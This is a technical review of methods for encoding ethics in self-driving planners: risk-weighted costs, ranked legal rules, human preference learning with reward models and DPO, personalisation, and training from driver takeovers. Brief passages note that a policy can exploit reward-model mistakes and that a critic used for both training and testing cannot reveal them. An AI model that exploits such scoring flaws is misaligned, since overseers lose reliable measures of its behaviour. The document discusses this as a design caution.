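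Equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues used in their test, also don't necessarily give each term equal influence. In this example, the average risk on path B is 0.004 and the greatest harm is 0.8, which is 200 times as large. The researchers allow for this by raising the harm to a power of at least 1, and any power above 1 shrinks it. But even the tenth power of 0.8 is about 0.11, so the harm term could still dominate, and choosing the exponent gives a person as much influence as choosing the weights.

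### Training a policy under an ethical cost

Developers can also use a written cost to train a policy, rather than to choose between paths on the road. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the same definition of risk to combine average risk, inequality and greatest harm into one ethical cost, without the responsibility discount. They revised the paper in November 2025 under the title *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, but the results given here come from the earlier version.

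At the system's decision level, the trained policy receives the positions and speeds of up to eight nearby vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. It chooses a target position across the width of the road, a target speed and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. At the execution level, conventional software fits a smooth curve to those targets and controls the steering and accelerator to follow it. The ethical cost affects only the decision level.

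During training, the policy earns a reward for ordinary driving goals such as speed and progress, while the ethical cost has to stay under a limit. The method solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\big]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $D(\pi)$ is its expected ethical cost over time and $\eta$ is the limit. The multiplier $\lambda$ works like a price on risk, which rises for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. Developers therefore decide how much ethical cost to allow, and training finds the price that achieves it. They still have to choose the weights inside the ethical cost.

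The reward also involves ethical choices. Li and Okhrin's policy gains 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. Under these rewards alone, hitting a cyclist is no worse than driving onto an empty verge, so nearly all the extra protection for the cyclist has to come from the ethical cost.

Danger is rare in ordinary traffic, so the ethical cost was close to zero in most training steps. Li and Okhrin therefore made the policy revisit the moments it had predicted badly, including the rare risky ones, more often. Without this, the policy did not stay within the limit.

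They trained on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's recordings of traffic in six American cities, replayed in a simulator, and tested on 75 others. Under the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 with the ethical cost and 0.099 with a selfish cost that counted only the car's own risk. It was 0.398 for a baseline policy with no risk cost. In one scene, the baseline pulled out to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road with congested oncoming traffic, while the ethical policy stayed behind the cyclist.

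Li and Okhrin emphasise that the ethical policy also put the car itself at less risk than the selfish one did (0.029 against 0.041). They infer that consideration for others protects the passenger too. The ethical policy was safer for the car at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest limit the selfish policy was safer (0.025 against 0.031).

The evidence that counting risk helps is stronger than the evidence that it matters whose risk is counted. When Li and Okhrin added a risk cost to the baseline as a simple penalty, the risk to others fell to almost the same level with the ethical cost (0.158) as with the selfish one (0.164). In a version of their system without memory of earlier moments, the risk to others at the strictest limit was higher with the ethical cost (0.213) than with the selfish one (0.158). The results also varied so much that the standard deviation of the best figure,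 0.074, is larger than the figure itself. Li and Okhrin used the same risk formula for training and scoring, so the scores would not reveal a mistake in it.

### Ranked rules and traffic law

A weighted cost lets a large enough gain in one term make up for a loss in another. Ranked rules prevent this, because a lower rule matters only when the higher ones leave more than one option. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022) points to "rulebooks", a formal method from the company Motional for ranking rules that may conflict.

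D'Amato and colleagues argue that American law already contains most of the ranking, so developers do not have to invent it. Beyond the traffic code, courts recognise a duty of care, which obliges every driver to take reasonable care to avoid hurting others, and a defence of necessity for people who break a rule to prevent something worse. The researchers see this body of law as a social contract that sets out the legal and ethical duties of driving.

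Their ranking puts the duty of care to each road user first, avoiding an imminent collision second and the explicit rules of the traffic code third. Where the code uses words that require judgement, such as "practicable", the vehicle may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving if the risk is not unreasonable. A vehicle may never breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.

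The main example is a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line. The planner first looks for a legal path that avoids the collision. If there is none and the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the line, provided it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the planned path. If crossing would bring the car too close to an oncoming vehicle, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

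This matches Florida's conditions for a necessity defence, which include a real and imminent threat, no reasonable lawful alternative, and a harm avoided that outweighs the harm caused. A Texas court went further in a related case and held that leaving a lane is not an offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

D'Amato and colleagues make the duty of care computable by surrounding the car with three zones. The outermost protects passenger comfort. The next marks the minimum distance the car must keep from others, which depends on speed, road surface and the type of road user. If anything enters the innermost zone, the planner treats it as a collision. The planner may break the traffic code only when it predicts a collision, not when the car would merely come too close to someone.

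The strongest argument for this approach is that the planner has less to predict than under harm minimisation. A planner that minimises harm must predict how badly each person would be hurt, and it may learn to favour hitting a cyclist with a helmet over one without, which punishes the cyclist who took more care. D'Amato and colleagues instead treat any collision as harm, regardless of severity. They also agree with the German commission that a car should not draw bystanders into a crash to save someone else.

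That simplicity is a drawback when one possible crash is much worse than another. Suppose the car could save the pedestrian by scraping the side of an oncoming lorry at low speed. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner could impose a small risk on the lorry driver to spare the pedestrian a large one. Under the ranked rules, the car brakes in its lane and hits the pedestrian, because the lorry driver was not part of the original conflict. Many people would find that hard to defend, although a real car could seldom reliably predict that the scrape would be minor.

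Traffic law also leaves everyday questions open. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 specialists a video of a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger needed to get to an important meeting on time. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about crossing the line. The resulting framework allows justified departures from the rules when strict compliance would undermine important values. Because no collision is imminent, D'Amato and colleagues would keep the car behind the cyclist unless local law made an exception. They would let it cross the line to pass a double-parked van where the law makes an exception for obstructions.

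D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may slow traffic. They argue that developers who think a rule is pointless should raise it with regulators, because otherwise each company would choose which laws to follow. This is a good reason to start from the law, though it does little to help people stuck behind the cyclist until the law changes. The views of the 18 specialists, some of whom came from the researchers' own professional networks, are also weak evidence of what the public would accept.

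### Judging behaviour and judging outcomes

Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, distinguish behaviour-based control, which prescribes what the vehicle does ("stop at the red light"), from outcome-based control, which sets a result and leaves the method open ("do not injure anyone"). They borrow the distinction from the economics of employment, where a firm can either supervise how people work or pay them for results.

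Whether a behavioural rule or an outcome measure works better depends on the task. A behavioural rule suits a stop sign because engineers can specify the right action in advance. An outcome measure suits merging onto a busy motorway, which is hard to specify step by step but fairly easy to judge afterwards. Di and colleagues note that behavioural rules are predictable but work poorly in unfamiliar situations, while systems trained on outcomes adapt better but make decisions that are harder to interpret. They classify imitation learning as behaviour-based and reinforcement learning as outcome-based.

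Judging driving by actual outcomes can reward luck. A car that passes a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare and touches nobody has had a good outcome. Risk-based costs correct for this by scoring the danger of the pass before its outcome is known. D'Amato and colleagues judge the pass similarly using a minimum distance, which is easier to check from a recording because nobody has to estimate a probability.

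The two approaches can also give conflicting verdicts on the same manoeuvre. When a car breaks a traffic law to avoid a crash, the outcome is right but the behaviour is prohibited, and Di and colleagues say that someone must then be able to justify what the car did. The necessity test offers one way to do this, because it lists what the developer would have to show, such as that the danger was imminent and that no lawful path would have avoided it.

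### Weights, harm estimates and missed pedestrians

With any of these methods, somebody still has to set the numbers. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the risk ceiling open. They want road users to settle them by social consensus, informed by studies of what people prefer. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individual users might choose different values. Setting the values nationally is defensible, but a passenger who lowered the weight on equality would shift risk onto pedestrians.

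The legal approach leaves more of the decision to legislatures and courts, which have better authority to make it. Engineers still have to turn "reasonable and prudent" into a distance in metres. The car drives carelessly if that distance is too short, but D'Amato and colleagues warn that too long a distance may make the planner rule out an evasive manoeuvre that would have worked.

Harm estimates introduce value judgements less visibly. In the formula above, a heavier vehicle changes speed less in a crash, so the estimated harm to the people inside it is lower. Other things being equal, a planner that minimises total risk will therefore direct more of it towards people in heavier vehicles than towards people in lighter ones, even if nobody intended this. The injury curve is also based on American crashes, although the planner's test scenarios included European and Chinese roads.

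Even a moderate error in these estimates can reverse a decision. If the model in the two-path example underestimates every risk to the pedestrian by half, the pedestrian's estimated risk is 0.003 on path A and 0.002 on path B, while the passenger's estimates stay the same. Path A then has the lower total risk and the lower maximum risk, 0.003 compared with the passenger's 0.004 on path B. The car therefore takes path A, which is worse for the pedestrian, even under the principle meant to protect the worst-off.

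A perception failure does even more damage, because the formulas cover only road users that the car has detected. If the car misses the pedestrian, it compares a passenger risk of 0.001 with one of 0.004 and takes path A whatever the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues model uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not about whether they are there. Li and Okhrin assume reliable perception. They calculate collision risk for pedestrians and cyclists from recordings of their future movements, with some random error added, and no car on the road could have that information.

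D'Amato and colleagues include rules for sensor failure. If the sensors stop detecting a pedestrian the car was about to hit, the car must act as if the pedestrian is still there and continue the emergency manoeuvre as far as it can. They also allow a buffer around the car for uncertainty about an object's position. These rules are sensible for failures the system can recognise, but they cannot help with a pedestrian it never detected.

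None of this work reports results from driving a real vehicle. Both ethical cost functions ran only in simulators, and D'Amato and colleagues illustrate their principles with diagrams. Companies may already use similar methods on the road. D'Amato and colleagues describe safety-distance rules from Mobileye and Nvidia and rulebooks from Motional, but give no road results for any of the three.

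## Teaching priorities through human comparisons and ratings

A developer can show people two ways of passing a cyclist and ask which is better, instead of writing a formula for how much the cyclist's risk should count. With enough answers, a model can learn to predict what people would prefer in situations that nobody has judged. The developer still decides whom to ask, which drives to show them and what happens when their answers conflict with a rule.

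### From votes to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each behaviour a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Dividing this probability by the probability of the opposite choice leaves $e^{r_A - r_B}$. Taking the logarithm gives the gap between the scores:

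$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

If 8 of 10 raters prefer A, the gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. An even split gives a gap of zero. Adding 100 to both scores has no effect because only the gap matters.

The scores also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer B to a third behaviour, C, which puts B ahead by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A is then about 2.08 ahead of C, and the model predicts that eight in nine people would prefer A to C. The prediction is good only if people judge all three behaviours on roughly the same scale.

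A score gap measures how consistently people choose one drive over another, not how much the choice matters. If 8 of 10 raters prefer gentler braking in one pair, and 8 of 10 prefer more room for a pedestrian in another, both gaps are 1.39. The same gap could also come from ten raters who are all somewhat unsure, or from eight who are certain and two who are equally certain of the opposite. A developer should treat those cases differently, even though the formula gives them the same score gap.

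Ratings, such as those in Waymo's dataset, keep some information about importance. A developer can train a model to predict the ratings directly, although one rater may give a 6 where another would give an 8. Converting ratings into comparisons avoids that problem but discards how far apart the ratings were.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

A list of scores covers only the drives that people have compared. A reward model can also score new drives, because it is a neural network that takes a description of the situation and the car's action and outputs a score. To score a drive with several steps, developers usually add up the scores of the steps.

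Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example with 8 votes against 2, a gap of 1.39 gives an average loss of 0.50. A gap of zero gives 0.69 and a gap of 3 gives 0.65, so the loss is higher both when the model gives the two options equal probability and when it gives the majority's choice too much.

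Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to produce drives with high scores. This training may also favor drives that the reward model scores highly by mistake, so developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, which is the policy that imitation learning produced.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. It starts from a known solution to the problem of earning a high reward while staying close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In situation $o$, the best policy gives path $y$ the probability

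$$\pi^*(y \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid o)\,e^{r(o,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy must stay near the reference and $Z(o)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(o,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid o)} + \beta \ln Z(o)$$

The last term is the same for every path in a given situation, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Developers can then train the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly on pairs of preferred paths $y^w$ and rejected paths $y^l$, with the loss that Yang and colleagues give for driving:

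$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid o)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid o)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls when the policy makes the preferred path more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were at the start of training.

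The value of $\beta$ affects how much influence a minority of raters keeps. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to take A or B, and 8 of 10 raters prefer A. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy takes A 80 per cent of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of A rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the policy takes A 94 per cent of the time. A car that always takes its most probable path will choose A every time, so the two raters who disagreed have no influence on its choice.

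Direct preference optimisation is simpler to run, but a separate reward model is easier to inspect. An auditor can use a reward model to score a car driving past different pedestrians in the same way, then check the scores for unfair differences. After direct preference optimisation, the auditor has to work out the implied scores from the probabilities of two policies.

### The Ethical Decision Head

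Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to use comparisons to teach a car how to act ethically in a crash, in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Their system would take over from the ordinary driving software when braking could no longer prevent a collision, and would either stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios according to a codebook and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They trained the system on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40.

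The codebook supplied two correct answers for each scenario. The "utilitarian" answer was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which was swerving left in 100 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to stay on course. This is a crude reading of Kant, and it doesn't match the researchers' own formula for a Kantian penalty, which punishes a swerve only if it hits somebody. The researchers used the Kantian version mainly to check that the training software worked, since a program could get every answer right while ignoring the scenario.

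Two raters from a general college population, neither with any formal teaching in the two theories, supplied the human feedback. They saw pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one. Mbrice and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the choices and combined its score with a fixed reward:

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{fixed}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}}$$

They could also add an explicit ethical penalty, but it was off by default.

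The policy trained with human feedback agreed with the casualty-minimising answer in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When the researchers removed the reward model and trained on the fixed reward alone, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the model learned "human ethics as humans practice it", and that the raters favoured inaction or self-sacrifice over redirecting harm to someone else.

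The evidence does not establish that conclusion. One reason is that the weights allow the raters' judgments to override the fixed rule. When the learned score and the fixed reward favour different actions, the learned score determines the choice if its gap between the actions is more than three-sevenths as large as the fixed reward's. Mbrice and colleagues limited the learned score to between −3 and 3, so it can separate two actions by as much as 6 points, which adds 4.2 to the total. The fixed reward is certain to determine the choice only if its own gap is more than 14 points. The researchers built this imbalance into the system, so it is not a finding about human morality.

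The paper's figures point to overfitting, a more ordinary explanation. During training, the reward model's score levelled off while performance on the casualty-minimising measure kept getting worse. The caption attributes this to the reward model "overfitting to human preference noise", meaning it had learned accidental features of a small set of answers. The researchers had already reduced the reward model's updates from every 10 training rounds to every 50 because of overfitting. If noise drove the result, the policy did not faithfully learn even these two people's beliefs.

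The trained policy's actions also look more like a training failure than a moral view. It sometimes swerved right but never left. Reluctance to redirect harm should discourage swerving either way, and a willingness to sacrifice the passengers gives no obvious reason to prefer one side. The left and right sides of the scenarios may have differed in some way that mattered to the raters, but a program that always swerved left would have matched the rule in half of the 200 scenarios.

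The two headline percentages are not directly comparable either. The 42.5 per cent is accuracy on 40 test scenarios, so each scenario accounts for 2.5 percentage points, while the 90.3 per cent is the highest point on a training curve. Human feedback probably reduced agreement with the rule, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The researchers compared the policy's choices only with the codebook. To test whether the policy had learned its raters' ethics, they would have to compare its choices with the raters' own in new scenarios. They also do not report how often the two raters agreed, and they acknowledge that the result may not hold for other people.

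Each scenario in the study was a single decision based on a list of numbers. No driving took place, even in simulation, and the picture from the CARLA driving simulator is only an illustration. The study is still a useful warning that adding a learned score to a fixed rule can produce a system that no longer follows the rule. However, disagreeing with casualty minimisation is not in itself an ethical failure. The German commission would also have refused to let a car kill an uninvolved bystander to reduce total casualties.

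### Separate questions about safety and progress

For ordinary driving, comparisons are most useful where a fixed rule would fail to capture what matters. Yang and colleagues note that computed scores often cannot capture whether a lane change is natural or whether a car yields at the right moment. DriveCritic addresses this with a vision-language model that learned from people's comparisons to judge which of two paths is better. The model can be used to test a driving policy or to supply rewards for training one. A developer who uses it for both would have trouble noticing its mistakes, because a policy that exploited them would also pass the test.

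The question "Which is better?" can be too broad when raters compare two drives. Suppose a rater prefers a car that clears a junction quickly to one that hesitates, even though the faster car came close to a cyclist. The answer does not show whether the rater accepted the near miss, overlooked it or thought the hesitation was worse.

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore asked about task success and safety separately. Their method, PreSa, uses comparisons of how well the car completed the task, plus a safe or unsafe label for each drive. To test whether separate answers worked better, the researchers also asked people for an overall preference that took both into account. They collected each kind of feedback in its own session and shuffled the drives to stop one answer from influencing another.

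PreSa trains the policy to agree with the task comparisons on the condition that it also agrees sufficiently with the safety labels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P_\theta(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[p_\theta(\text{correct safety label})\big] \ge \delta$$

Here $\tau^+$ is the preferred drive, $\tau^-$ is the rejected one, and $\delta$ is the required level of agreement. A policy agrees with a "safe" label by raising that drive's likelihood, relative to the reference policy, more than it does for the average drive in the data. It agrees with an "unsafe" label by making the drive less likely. As in Li and Okhrin's method, a multiplier puts more weight on agreement while the policy is below $\delta$.

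The researchers tested PreSa on an intersection and a U-turn in a simple highway simulator. Human evaluators, who did not know which method had produced each drive, judged 85 per cent of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77 per cent for a policy trained on the overall preferences and 63 per cent for a version of an existing method that trains separate reward and cost models. The policy trained on the overall preferences also did slightly worse than PreSa on task completion.

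These results favour asking about safety separately, but the test was small. Gong and colleagues used 10 drives per method with each of three random starting points. If that means 30 drives per task, the difference between 85 and 77 per cent is about five drives out of 60. In describing the human experiments, they also don't say how many labellers or evaluators they used, so the safety labels could reflect one person's idea of a safe gap.

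The safety condition applies only to the average over the data, so a policy can meet it while still getting some dangerous drives wrong. The condition also depends on accurate labels. In a simulated task with a rolling ball, PreSa's safety cost was 0.09 with correct labels, well below the limit of 1, but rose to 1.49 when the researchers flipped 30 per cent of the labels.

In another test with computer-generated feedback, Gong and colleagues removed every comparison in which the preferred behaviour was unsafe, and the policy then failed to learn safe behaviour. If the same is true on roads, a developer who finds that raters like a fast but dangerous pass should keep the comparison and label the pass as unsafe.

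### What happens to disagreement

Raters will disagree about progress, comfort and even safety. A single reward model combines all their answers, so in effect it is a voting system. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, draw on a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that, with unlimited data, the model's Bradley-Terry scores rank behaviours by their Borda count. A behaviour's Borda count is the share of people who would prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

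This makes the choice of alternatives important. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist and can overtake now, wait for a wider gap or stay behind for the whole road. Sixty per cent of raters rank the options in that order. The other 40 per cent rank waiting first, staying behind second and overtaking now last.

| Option | Preferred to overtaking now | Preferred to waiting | Preferred to staying behind | Average |
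|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wait for a wider gap | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Stay behind | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Waiting gets the highest score. If the developer never shows raters the option of staying behind, overtaking beats waiting by 60 to 40. Including the option of staying behind therefore changes how the car treats the cyclist, even though no rater ranked it first.

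Lin and Brown ask whether shared ideas about safety can survive this mixing. They model each person's reward as the sum of that person's own goals and a penalty $K$ for anything unsafe, which is the same for everyone. For a drive of $L$ steps, they prove that a single reward model will rank every safe drive above every unsafe one if

$$K > 2L \times (\text{the largest personal reward for one step})$$

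For a drive of 100 steps, with personal rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty for an unsafe moment must exceed 200. No personal gain elsewhere in the drive can then make up for that moment. This is a strong assumption about people, since drivers follow too closely every day to save a few seconds.

Even where the assumption holds, the largest group of raters can dominate the rest of the score. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the reward model ranks all behaviour exactly as that group does. In their experiments, when the majority had ten times as much data as the others, the model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour but gave too much reward to the majority's own goals.

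One proposal is to learn several different behaviours from a crowd's preferences and train a second policy to choose among them. Across six simulated control tasks, this reduced safety violations to 2 or 3 per cent of the level reached by training on the task reward alone. None of the tasks involved road driving, and the researchers calculated every preference from reward functions instead of asking people. The simulated raters all agreed about what was unsafe, whereas real people may disagree.

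Another approach treats disagreement as information about how people's preferences differ. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, point out that standard reward learning treats conflicting answers as noise. Their method looks for a few main directions in which preferences vary, without knowing who gave which answer. A new user then answers some comparisons, and the system estimates how much weight that person gives to each direction.

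In a simulated highway test, the method predicted held-out preferences with 79 per cent accuracy, against 70 per cent for a single reward model. Knowing which answers came from the same person raised this to 85 per cent. The driving improved less clearly. The version that did not know who gave which answers averaged 5.1 points of reward and the single reward model 4.3, with far larger variation between runs.

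The highway test used constructed users who each cared about only one thing: speed, staying in the right-hand lane or avoiding collisions. This makes their preferences easy to separate, but it also shows a danger in personalisation, because a system that perfectly served the user who cared only about speed would give no weight to collisions.

### Personalised driving and other people's risk

In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied personalisation with 30 drivers, who completed a questionnaire and drove 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals. The system learned each driver's habits from the questionnaire and these drives, rather than from comparisons, and also responded to requests such as "I'm in a rush".

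Ten evaluators compared the system's driving with each driver's own recordings and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The four drivers reported in detail had average ratings between 7.8 and 8.7. Two of them had supplied no driving data for the personalised training, so the system seems able to infer some of a person's style from a questionnaire. These similarity ratings do not measure whether the driving would feel safe to other road users, such as cyclists.

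A user's request for a particular driving style changes the reward for safety, progress and comfort. The safety part depends on time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The reward penalises the policy when time to collision falls below a minimum, which is lower when the user asks for aggressive driving. A language model proposed the weights and minimums within preset bounds, and experts reviewed them.

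Under aggressive instructions, the car completed 67.4 per cent of its test routes, compared with 71.6 per cent under conservative ones. When the researchers kept the reward weights fixed and varied only the safety and comfort thresholds, the success rate stayed at about 71 per cent for every style. This suggests that putting more weight on speed caused most of the loss. The effect also varied between drivers. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction reduced the overall driving score for one driver's profile from 95 to 84, while the other three lost less than 2 points each.

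An owner's driving preferences can therefore plausibly raise other people's risk, because a shorter time to collision with another car reduces the safety margin for both cars. Wang and colleagues did not measure the risk to others separately, and a lower success rate does not show who would have been hurt.

Banning personalisation would go too far, because people already drive in different styles and a personalised car might still be safer than its owner. It would be better to let owners choose the route or how quickly the car accelerates on an empty road, but to set the minimum distance from other road users regardless of owners' preferences.

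### Choosing raters and fixing limits

Raters should include people who bear the risk as well as people who sit in the car. Suppose 90 drivers and 10 cyclists judge two ways of passing a bicycle, and 70 per cent of the drivers but none of the cyclists prefer the closer pass. The closer pass wins by 63 to 37 if every vote counts equally, but the wider pass wins by 65 to 35 if the two groups count equally. Giving the groups equal weight seems fairer here, because the cyclists face most of the danger and the drivers save only a little time.

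The right number of raters depends on how precise the score has to be. With 8 votes out of 10, a standard 95 per cent range for the true level of support runs from about 49 to 94 per cent, so the score gap could be from roughly zero to 2.8. With 80 votes out of 100, the gap's range narrows to 0.9 to 1.9. More answers from the same two people, as in the Ethical Decision Head study, would give a better estimate of their views but would not make them representative of anyone else.

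What the raters see also affects what the car learns. Developers should hide what happened next so that raters don't reward luck. Showing the scene from a cyclist's position as well as the car's would help raters notice a pass that feels safe only from inside the car. Raters should be able to see that a pedestrian is a child when they judge ordinary driving, but not when they compare unavoidable crashes, where German Rule 9 applies.

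Developers should store each rater's answers separately under a code that does not reveal the person's name. They can then see whether an 80 per cent majority reflects general uncertainty or one group's consistent objection, and they can later change how much each rater's answers count without collecting them again. If wheelchair users consistently object to a manoeuvre that everyone else likes, someone should look into why before training continues, because the other raters may have missed a hazard.

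Some limits should not depend on ratings. The European codes support at least two: the car must not use personal features to choose between people in an unavoidable crash, and it must not break traffic law for comfort or speed. A minimum distance or time to collision that owners cannot lower would also be sensible. A large penalty in the reward is not enough to enforce these limits, because a policy can still break them in situations its training did not cover. The car should also check each proposed path while driving, discard any that cross a limit, and use learned preferences only to choose among the rest. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner applies its ceiling on risk in much the same way. The car also needs a fallback, such as braking, for when every path crosses a limit.

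## Learning from drivers' takeovers

Unlike raters, who judge driving on a screen after the event, a driver who takes the wheel judges it on the road, in a situation that the policy's own driving led to. The developer gets this correction at little extra cost. But the driver is trying to avoid a crash or reach the right exit, not to label data, so a policy can easily learn the wrong thing from the record.

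### From DAgger to takeover logs

DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) relies on an expert's corrections, which are awkward to collect in a moving car. The expert has to turn a wheel that has no effect while the policy steers, so they cannot feel how the car would have responded. HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger (Kelly et al., 2019), lets the human choose when to take control. The system records the human's driving until the policy resumes control, adds it to the training data and trains the policy to imitate it.

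Imitating the correction does not directly use the fact that the human rejected what the car was doing. Later methods that also use the rejection did much better in simulation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, found that HG-DAgger's policy reached its destination in 30 per cent of test drives and their own in 83 per cent. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, got 20 per cent for HG-DAgger and 85 per cent for their method. However, both groups were testing their own methods, which also learned from the car's unassisted driving. A simpler method, which gives takeovers more weight during imitation, reached 70 per cent in the first study and 61 per cent in the second.

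Methods for whole fleets usually collect takeovers first and retrain later. *DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle for self-driving buses on fixed routes. The software records a takeover only when 30 consecutive frames of automated driving are followed by 20 of manual driving, so a flicker in the control signal does not count. The bus saves the frames around the switch and uploads them. Once enough cases accumulate, a server retrains the planner and tests it, and the buses receive the new version only if it passes.

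### What a takeover can mean

The simplest way to use a takeover is to train the policy to copy the recorded path. If the policy plans six seconds ahead and the driver takes over after two, that path contains two seconds of the car's own driving and four seconds of the driver's correction. A policy that copies it learns to make the mistake and then correct it. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes 1.5 seconds late has already travelled about 21 metres.

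A driver may take over unnecessarily, or for reasons unrelated to how the car was driving. These takeovers would look similar in a log that records only who was in control.

| What happened | What copying the record teaches | Better use of the record |
|---|---|---|
| The driver braked late for a merging van | To brake late | Move the braking earlier |
| The driver braked for a cyclist whom the car would have passed safely | To avoid a safe manoeuvre | Keep the car's original plan |
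| The car was in the wrong lane for its exit | To change lane at the last moment | Teach an earlier lane change, as a navigation case |
| The driver decided to stop at a shop | To stop for no visible reason | Leave it out of training |
| The car failed to detect debris on the road | To brake for something it cannot see | Use it to improve object detection |

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues try to correct late and unnecessary takeovers without asking drivers for their reasons. After they removed incomplete recordings from their 60-second logs, 11,162 takeovers and about 4 million frames remained. Lane changes accounted for 33.5 per cent of the original takeovers, almost as much as navigation.

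Their method first creates alternatives to the path the vehicle actually took. Some of these start the driver's correction earlier:

$$\tau_j(s) = p(s + \Delta_j) - p(\Delta_j)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the vehicle's recorded position $s$ seconds after the given moment, and $\Delta_j$ is a shift of between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. The subtraction makes the new path start where the car is. If the driver began to swerve after three seconds, a two-second shift produces a path that swerves after one second.

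A swerve that was safe in one place may hit a kerb if it starts 20 metres sooner. Ren and colleagues illustrate four examples, and in two of them, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some of the shifted paths left the drivable area. They therefore add the 32 paths that the deployed policy proposed at that moment, plus three randomly altered versions of each. One of the car's own plans may be the best option if the takeover was unnecessary. With the recorded path and five shifted ones, this makes 134 candidates.

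A second network, the scorer, then learns to rank the candidates. For ordinary automated driving, and for human driving after a takeover, it learns to give higher scores to paths close to the recorded one. For the six seconds before a takeover, it learns mainly to score the recorded path below the general level of the alternatives, without a label showing which alternative would have been right. The final policy succeeded in 81.39 per cent of test scenes with this method, and in 76.31 per cent when the researchers instead trained the scorer to treat the driver's recorded path as the better one.

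The last step replaces some of the paths the policy learns to copy. A replacement must fall within the six seconds before a takeover and score more than 0.1 higher than the recorded path. About 34 per cent of the paths in that window met the second condition. Without these two restrictions, the replacement rate rose to 78 per cent and success fell by two percentage points. Ren and colleagues then retrained only the parts of the policy that propose and choose paths. The scorer does not run on the vehicle, so it does not slow the driving software.

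They tested the policies on held-out takeovers, which they rebuilt as simulated scenes with camera images and laser scans. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each policy succeeded.

| Type of scene | Deployed policy | Direct imitation of takeovers | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94 | 84.90 | 92.65 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40 | 78.95 | 82.46 |
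| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.82 | 38.78 | 51.02 |
| Junction | 67.72 | 74.07 | 77.25 |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.55 | 63.83 | 72.34 |
| All 587 valid scenes | 70.87 | 75.30 | 81.60 |

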